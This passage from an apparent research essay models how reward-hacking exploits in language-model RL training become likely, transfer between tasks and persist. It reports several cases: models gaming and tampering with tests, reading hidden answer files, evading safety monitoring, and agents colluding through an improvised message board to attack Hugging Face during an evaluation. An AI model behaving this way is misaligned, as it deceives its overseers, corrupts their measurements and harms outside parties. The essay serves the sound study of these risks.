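Each gradient lists how much a small increase in each parameter would raise the log-probability of its output. The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. It is positive when parameter changes that make y more likely mostly make x more likely too, and it equals the lengths of the two gradients times the cosine of the angle between them. If y scored below average, A(y) is negative and the effect reverses. The formula does not include the reward for x.

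*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) proves a version of this result that sums the effects of every word in every sampled output. The error is proportional to η² times the squared length of the overall gradient, so the formula is reliable for single small steps but less reliable over a whole run.

### A lookup table and a network

In a lookup table, every output on every task has its own parameter, as in the three-outcome example. An update on one task then has no effect on any other task. For two different outputs on the same task, the inner product is

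Σ π(k)² − π(x) − π(y),

where k runs over all outputs. When x is very rare, π(x) is negligible, so every rare output gets practically the same change in log-probability. A rare exploit can gain only because common outputs lose, and rare gibberish gains just as much. For an exploit to go from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ this way, training would have to wipe out outputs that originally held at least 99.99% of the probability.

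A network uses the same parameters for many outputs. Before a language model outputs a word, it turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Tomihari found that feature vectors from different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, compared with close to zero for random vectors of that size. One part of the inner product depends only on these vectors. When they point in broadly similar directions, this part of a positive update favours the sampled word over every other word, even in unrelated contexts. A coding model rewarded for typing the name of a test file on one task could therefore become more likely to type it on others. The other part depends on how the parameters shape the feature vectors and can distinguish between contexts better. Prime Intellect's hidden reward for "Tuesday" had side effects of this kind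 on other words, and Deng and colleagues had to include effects between problems in their simulator.

Training can make an output more likely even if it is absent from the training data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses and widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected one. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" started at 0.85 and fell to an average low of 0.01, while other words, including "Yes", became more likely. They prove that, apart from a term shared by all the other words, a word gains in proportion to the inner product between its own output vector and the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Because the vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, their difference can point in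 a direction that has little to do with "No".

A policy-gradient update on two samples with equal and opposite advantages points in the same direction as this preference update, so the same effect could occur in reinforcement learning. The effect can also make a model less safe. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct only to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For most prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. However, the model failed to refuse about a quarter of the time before this training, so the result doesn't show how far training can raise the probability of a very rare behaviour.

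### From one in 100 million to one in 10,000

Suppose a company trains its coding model on two kinds of task. In the first, the test file is writable, and the model edits it in 1% of attempts. In the second, the tests run on a separate machine, and the model fakes the result with probability 10⁻⁸. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the log-odds of these two exploits. In the two-outcome model, every update on the first kind of task moves the parameters along g₁, either forwards or backwards. For each unit by which the easy exploit's log-odds rise, the hard exploit's log-odds change by

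r = ⟨g₂, g₁⟩ / ‖g₁‖².

The easy exploit's log-odds rise by 9.2 as it goes from 1% to 99% of attempts. The table shows the hard exploit's probability at that point and the average time the model would then take to first sample it, with 1,024 rollouts per step on the second kind of task.

| r | Probability of the hard exploit | Average wait for the first sample |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.8 million steps |
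| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 98,000 steps |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 980 steps |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10 steps |

With r = 1, the model samples the hard exploit almost immediately after learning the easy one, even though no earlier update included it. The policy gradient can then reinforce the hard exploit directly if it earns more reward than the average attempt on its own tasks.

A value of 1 is plausible even for two such different exploits, because moderate increases in the probability of each step multiply over a long exploit. Suppose the hard exploit has ten steps and the model takes each one with probability 16%. If the easy exploit's takeover raises each probability to 40%, the probability of the whole sequence rises from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. An engineer who looked at any one step would see a moderate change in a fairly common action, such as searching for the program that reports the results.

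The same compounding can also make an exploit less likely. A model that takes the first few steps of an exploit and gets no further usually receives less reward than it would for honest work, so training on the second kind of task makes those steps rarer. The gradients also change direction as the parameters move, so r will not stay constant over a whole run.

### Alignment is different from volume

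Local geometry changes the exploration probability at later checkpoints, an effect that the volume share does not capture. In the linear formula for Gaussian noise, an exploit's nearby share depends only on its current probability and the length of its gradient. Two exploits with p = 10⁻⁸ and s = 2 therefore each fill about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of the neighbourhood. But if r is 1 for the first and −0.5 for the second, the easy exploit's takeover makes the first a million times more likely than the second.

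Random perturbations are also a poor way to find alignment. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the cosine between g₁ and a random direction is typically about 0.00001. The cosine could easily be much larger between exploits that share words, commands or intermediate aims.

Honest training could raise or lower an exploit's probability in the same way. *TraPO* (2025), which proposes a training method for datasets where only some questions have answers, assumes that the gradients of correct responses to different questions align, while those of correct and incorrect responses are nearly orthogonal. If the gradients of honest repairs and exploits were also nearly orthogonal, honest training would hardly affect an exploit's probability. But this seems doubtful for coding agents, which open files and run tests both when they repair a function and when they tamper with the test file.

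### Measured transfer between exploits

In several experiments, researchers have trained a model on one exploit and measured another that earned no reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained language models to exploit a learned reward while a second network tried to detect the exploits. Training on coding exploits raised the rate of sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

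Khalifa and colleagues tested their Countdown models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They showed the models up to three test cases per problem and hid the rest, and another language model judged whether each solution cheated. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% cheated for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 38% after the warm-up and reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% to 41%. The models cheated by hard-coding the visible answers, whereas in Countdown they had rewritten the checking code.

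Some of this increase came from the few hacks in the warm-up. The effect of reinforcement learning is clearer in Qwen3-8B, whose rate was still only 3% after the warm-up and then rose to 17%. But these rates may exaggerate the effect, because they are shares of the solutions that pass the visible tests. If reinforcement learning made a model worse at honest programming, fewer honest solutions would pass, and the cheating share would rise even if the number of cheating solutions stayed the same.

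In all these results, the odds of the unrewarded exploit rose by a factor of about 2.5 to 20. A twentyfold increase would take an exploit from one in 100 million to one in 5 million. With 1,024 rollouts a step, the chance of sampling it in 1,000 steps would rise from 1% to about 19%. But if the odds of each step in the ten-step exploit rose by a factor of 2.5, the whole sequence would be about a thousand times more likely. The first calculation is closer to the truth if transfer acts on an exploit as a whole, and the second if it acts on each step. The experiments don't show which is right, because every behaviour they measured was already fairly common, at 3% or more.

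Training on low-harm hacks can also lead to worse ones. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that this training made undesirable hacking more common, and that the increase was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, which probably makes transfer easier. Harmful hacking was also already common in some models without this fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini hacked more than half of the tasks on which hacking required serious harm and evading oversight.

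The results are less consistent for severe misbehaviour. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model at the AI company Anthropic on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model launched unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring, but it behaved well in tests without a clear grader. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a similar experiment with the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, which learned to hack coding environments but did not become egregiously misaligned.

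Transfer can also be weak between programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues saw less hacking on a set of harder LeetCode problems than on HumanEval, with a rate of 14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Gradient alignment gives no reason to expect equal transfer, and transfer should be strongest where the new situation requires words and plans that training has already reinforced, as when Anthropic's model could see what would grade it. This is still a guess, because none of these experiments measured the inner products.

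### Signs inside the model before hacking is common

If training can make an exploit more likely before the model uses it often, tests of the model's knowledge might reveal the change early. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for such signs in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. They trained it with GRPO on programming problems whose test software had three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that evaluates as equal to anything the tests compare it with.

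At each checkpoint, Beigi, Jin and Huang showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way it could pass the tests while failing the task. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. Good answers to the first question became common at about step 27, to the second at step 47 and to the third at step 103. Sustained hacking, which they define as a rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

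The PRIME score is the share of known hacks for which the model gave good answers to all three questions. Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5%, those with a high score had an average hacking rate of 37% after 20 more steps, compared with 5% for those with a low score.

The score rises during training, so it may partly reflect how long a model has trained. Among checkpoints with little hacking, those with high scores probably come later in a run and may already hack at 4% instead of 0.1%. Comparing checkpoints with exactly the same hacking rate and training step would show how much information the score adds beyond those two.

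The model was also already sampling exploits when the later signs appeared. At step 40, for example, it used the object that equals anything, though its answers to the third question were not yet good. The score therefore forecasts when hacking will become common, but the experiment doesn't show an exploit's probability rising before the model first samples it.

In another experiment, Beigi, Jin and Huang switched a hacking model to a reward that used the complete tests. The hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the faulty reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. The visible 3% rate could explain the faster return, so it isn't clear evidence of a hidden disposition to hack. In the two-outcome model, starting at 3% instead of somewhere between 0.1% and 0.4% would produce the same speed-up.

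Their intervention on the model's internal state is more direct evidence. They found directions in that state associated with good answers to the three questions, and removing those directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points. Accuracy on separate coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%. The intervention also made some partly correct solutions rarer and ordinary failures more common, so it did not affect hacking alone. Still, it suggests that training builds up something that supports hacking, and rewarding other behaviour could in principle strengthen it too.

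### What a count of zero can show

Finding no exploits before training and a few afterwards doesn't show that training created the exploit, which may have been too rare to show up before. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n outputs almost always contains no hits, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

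If an exploit never appears in n rollouts, we can rule out with 95% confidence only per-rollout probabilities above about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is roughly 0.05. Ruling out probabilities above 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million rollouts without the exploit, and ruling out those above 10⁻⁸ takes 300 million.

Showing that a probability has risen takes even more rollouts. Suppose training raises an exploit's probability from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, and the experimenter draws the same number of rollouts before and after. If the probability had not changed, each hit would be equally likely to come from either sample, so the chance that five hits all came from the second sample would be about 3%. The experimenter needs about 9 million rollouts from each model for a 95% chance of at least five hits after training. The two samples together would contain almost as many rollouts as all of Deng and colleagues' training runs.

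If an exploit is rare enough, failing to detect a hundredfold increase in its probability in a few thousand rollouts is no evidence against the increase. Reports of weak transfer may likewise be right about common behaviour but miss large relative changes in rare behaviour.

Some methods measure small probabilities with less compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes a method that steers a model's internal state to make harmful outputs common, samples from the steered model, and weights each output by how much less likely it is under the original. For example, if half of the steered rollouts contain the exploit and their average weight is 2 × 10⁻⁸, the original probability is 10⁻⁸. This works badly if the steered model carries out the exploit in ways the original almost never would, because a few rollouts then receive nearly all the weight. *Forecasting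 Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead measures the probability that each of many prompts produces a behaviour, and uses the most extreme values to forecast failures at a larger scale.

For a known exploit, an experimenter can avoid sampling by writing out attempts and calculating their log-probability. The experimenter could train the model only on tasks with writable test files and track the log-probability of a few dozen versions of the separate-machine exploit across checkpoints. Honest transcripts of similar length and style would be the controls, since training can make a whole style of writing more likely. The experimenter could also calculate the inner products at each step and check whether their running total predicts the change in log-probability. A rise of nine units relative to the controls would make the exploit about 8,000 times more likely, even though no rollout in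 the run could have contained it.

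## How does an extreme exploit ever get sampled?

Even if an exploit becomes 8,000 times more likely, its reward has no effect on training until a rollout contains the whole exploit. Suppose that faking the result on the separate test machine takes six steps, that only the last step earns a reward, and that the coding model takes each step with probability 5% once it has completed the previous ones. The model would then complete the sequence in 0.05⁶ of its rollouts, or one in 64 million on average.

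Rewarding intermediate steps greatly reduces the number of tries needed to find the exploit. If training rewards every new step and makes it reliable before the model has to find the next one, the model needs about 20 tries per step, or about 120 for all six, not counting the rollouts needed to make each step reliable. If training rewards only the third and sixth steps, the model has to find two stretches of three steps, at about 8,000 tries each. The number of tries therefore depends mainly on the longest stretch without a reward.

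Better reasoning can make an extreme exploit more likely to be sampled, even without any intermediate reward. If it raises the probability of each step to 50%, the whole sequence appears in 1.6% of rollouts, a million times as often as before.

The probability of each step can also vary widely between tasks while averaging 5%. Suppose it is 50% on one task in a hundred, perhaps because the model can't solve those tasks honestly, and low enough on the rest to keep the average at 5%. The whole sequence then appears in about 1.6 of every 10,000 rollouts, which is 10,000 times as often as with a uniform 5%. Nearly all of those rollouts come from the 1% of tasks where each step is likely.

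### Collecting more rollouts

At 1,024 rollouts per training step, 64 million rollouts take 62,500 steps. Deng and colleagues collected less than a third as many rollouts across all 325 of their coding runs.

A single hit would also hardly change the policy. In the two-outcome model, with GRPO groups of 16 and a step size of 1, one hit among 1,024 rollouts raises the exploit's odds by about 0.4%. Doubling the odds takes about 180 hits, or about 8.5 billion rollouts for an exploit this rare. A larger training run can therefore find a very rare exploit long before it can make the exploit common.

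### Rewards along the way

Rewards along the way can lead to a strange exploit, as in a game of hide-and-seek that Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They trained two teams of simulated agents in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. After a preparation phase, the hiders received a reward of 1 at each moment when all of them were hidden from the seekers, and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. No reward depended directly on moving boxes or ramps.

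At first the agents ran and chased. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and 10 million episodes later the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the arena. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents push themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the project that it had not known the environment allowed some of these strategies.

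A random policy would almost never have gone box surfing against a finished shelter. The seekers found it after training had taught them to use ramps and the hiders had made ordinary chasing and ramp use less rewarding. Partial success also earned reward, since a seeker that saw into the shelter for only ten moments would score 20 points more than one that saw nothing. Even so, about 270 million episodes passed between the hiders' defence against ramps and box surfing. That count includes learning time, so it doesn't give the probability of the missing steps, but it fits the idea that the hardest unrewarded stretch takes up most of the search.

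Baker and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for reaching situations they had rarely visited. A lone agent moved boxes a lot when the bonus counted only box positions, but far less when it also counted details such as rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe. The bonus therefore worked best when the experimenters had already picked out the kind of novelty that mattered, which they could not do for an exploit nobody has thought of.

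### Searching within one rollout

A capable model can also search within a single rollout. Suppose it can see whether each of the six steps worked and can try each one up to 20 times. Its chance of getting past a step rises from 5% to 64%, and its chance of completing all six rises to about 7%. Like intermediate rewards, feedback such as a file opening or a command succeeding lets the model identify which steps to keep, even if the reward arrives only at the end. If the model could see only whether the whole sequence had worked, 20 complete attempts would make success only 20 times as likely as one attempt would.

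*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave when such a search is possible. The models played text-based games alongside a simulated file system containing deliberate loopholes, and a program recorded whenever a model used one. In one experiment, each model played 20 series of ten consecutive games of Wordle, in which a player guesses a five-letter word. The model remembered all the earlier games in a series, and a hidden file contained the answer.

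GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes read the file, often only after several games. Once a model had read it, it almost always did so again in later games. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never read the file in this experiment. The models' parameters stayed the same, so the change in behaviour came entirely from the contents of their memory.

At least part of the repeated hacking that Roth and colleagues call "addictive" has a simpler explanation. A model has to search the file system before its first hack, but afterwards it knows the path and needs only one command. The model may also have been readier to hack from the start in the series that contain a first hack. Reading the file counted as a hack even if the model opened it out of curiosity, although the reasoning models wrote before some hacks shows that they knew they were cheating.

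Other results from the same games fit the arithmetic of steps. Hacking generally became more common as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. It became rarer as the loophole got harder to reach. The easiest loophole was a file whose location the prompt revealed, and the hardest was an encrypted file with its key stored elsewhere. Roth and colleagues planted every loophole for a model to find, so these exploits are still simple compared with faking a result on another machine.

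### The Hugging Face incident

A much more extreme search took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal tests with ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them began communicating through an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

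According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would reject those answers. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online.

Impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. This resembles the earlier example in which a few unusual tasks produced nearly all the hits. OpenAI also found in its technical report that agents were more likely to use the message board when they were allowed more reasoning, which gave them more time to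 search.

The board let the agents combine their discoveries. In the six-step example, suppose that 50 agents each try every step once and share whatever works. There is a 92% chance that at least one of them finds a given step, and a 62% chance that together they find all six. An agent working alone would succeed 1.6 times in 100 million. The real attack was much less orderly, but Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

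An agent's chance of joining also depended heavily on what the others were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. The 700 participants made up at most a few per cent of all the agents launched, but that share is not an exploration probability in the sense used so far, because an agent that never saw the board might have had almost no chance of attacking Hugging Face.

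### From discovery to reinforcement

The attack happened in an evaluation, where scores are not used to update the model's parameters. The July rollouts therefore show that the models could find the attack, but not that training reinforced it. The attack did not raise the agents' scores. OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its answer, so the simpler cheat would have been enough. If the same events had happened during training, the reward would not have favored the attack over that cheat.

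Training had, however, reinforced some related behaviour earlier. In one case that OpenAI describes, a model had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, submitted a copy and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such probing of the environment became more common during one of the training runs for the internal research model whose copies later made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more serious during training.

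A plausible account is that training rewarded some of the steps separately, on easier tasks, and that the agents then combined them through a long search during the evaluation. OpenAI says only that the earlier reinforcement may have contributed. Probing could also have become more common because the model became more capable or persistent for other reasons. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. To test the account, OpenAI could retrain the model from an early checkpoint without those rewards, give both versions the same impossible tasks, and compare how often each starts probing its surroundings.

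Test conditions mattered as well as the parameters. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A probability measured in one setting can therefore be a very poor estimate for another, even for the same model.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

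An engineer would like to know about a rare exploit before a large run produces it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* offers a way to do this, by extrapolating from the prompts in a small sample that are most likely to produce the behaviour. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that

−log Q(n) ≈ C / n^b,

where C and b are positive constants. This is equivalent to a straight line when one plots −log(−log Q) against log n. The method fits that line to the ten highest values in the sample and extends it to larger n.

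For example, suppose the exploit's probability on the coding tasks is 10⁻⁹ at the top 1% mark and 10⁻⁶ at the top 0.1% mark. A tenfold increase in n cuts the exponent by a third, from 9 to 6. If this pattern continues, two more tenfold increases give probabilities of 10⁻⁴ for the top task in 10,000 and about 0.2% for the top task in 100,000. An engineer could make this forecast from about a thousand tasks without ever sampling the exploit, by calculating the probability of a written-out attempt on each task.

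The researchers tested the method on Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and questions that offered a misaligned choice. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes for those requests, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

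Each line is fitted to only ten values, so one unusual prompt can change the forecast a lot. The small sample must also include the kinds of task on which the exploit is realistic. If those make up only one in 5,000 tasks, a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none of them, and the fitted line then describes the wrong tasks. The researchers tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and not on users who adapt to the model's answers.

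A forecast also becomes less reliable as training changes the policy. The method treats prompts as independent draws, but in the Hugging Face incident one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others on the message board did. A sample of agents working alone could not have shown how they would behave once they found each other. The engineer also has to specify the behaviour in advance, and probably nobody had specified box surfing before the seekers did it.

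### Keeping an exploit after finding it

Parameter-space volume doesn't directly affect these searches, but it could affect what happens after the first hit. Suppose each update on other tasks randomly shifts the exploit's log-odds by about 0.01. Over the 62,500 updates between two hits on the six-step exploit, these shifts typically add up to a net change of about 2.5, which makes the exploit about 12 times more or less likely. One hit raises its odds by only 0.4%, so a single discovery would have almost no lasting effect.

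An exploit that has already taken over is much more stable. When it appears in 99% of rollouts, its log-odds are 4.6. If it then stopped earning more than honest work, the random shifts would take about 210,000 updates to add up to 4.6. If the log-odds were ten times as sensitive to parameter changes, they would take only about 2,100. An exploit that occupies a small region of parameter space could therefore disappear sooner once the reward no longer supports it.

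Higher sensitivity also increases the volume of exploiting policies around a model before takeover but reduces it afterward, so an exploit that random perturbations easily produce is also easy for them to remove. In the linear formula for Gaussian noise, the share of exploiting policies around a model that almost never exploits grows with s, the typical shift in log-odds. Around a model that exploits 99% of the time, this share falls from almost 100% at s = 1 to 68% at s = 10.

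However, while the exploit earns more than honest work, the policy gradient keeps pulling its log-odds back up. In the linear model, doubling the length of the gradient g makes this pull four times as strong. It also doubles the size of the random shifts, which quadruples their variance if the noise is equally strong in every direction. The ratio of pull to variance stays the same, and the process runs four times as fast. On these assumptions, a more sensitive exploit appears and disappears faster but is no less likely to survive in the long run.

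The linear model probably makes long exploits look too stable. If a model completes each of six steps 99% of the time, it completes the whole sequence 94% of the time. If noisy updates reduce the success rate of each step to 89%, the model completes the whole sequence only 50% of the time, while a one-step exploit would still work 89% of the time. An extreme exploit may therefore take more luck to find and also need more precise parameters to stay reliable.

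The hide-and-seek experiments offer weak evidence that noisy updates can prevent progress. Baker and colleagues found that halving the batch size from 64,000 to 32,000 hardly changed the number of episodes the agents needed to reach the ramp defence. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged. Smaller batches make each update noisier, so the agents may have found useful steps and then lost them. Other kinds of training instability would explain the result equally well, and the ramp defence was a legitimate strategy rather than an exploit.

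A direct test would start with two checkpoints that each use a different exploit in 99% of rollouts. The exploits should take the same number of steps and earn the same reward, but the share of nearby policies that use the exploit should be much smaller for one than for the other. The experimenter would continue training with the exploits' reward advantage over honest work intact and measure how often each exploit appeared. If the exploit with the smaller share kept disappearing even though the model still sampled it and it still earned more than honest work, volume would be limiting its persistence. If both survived, the experimenter could remove the reward advantage and see whether the exploit with the smaller share disappeared first.
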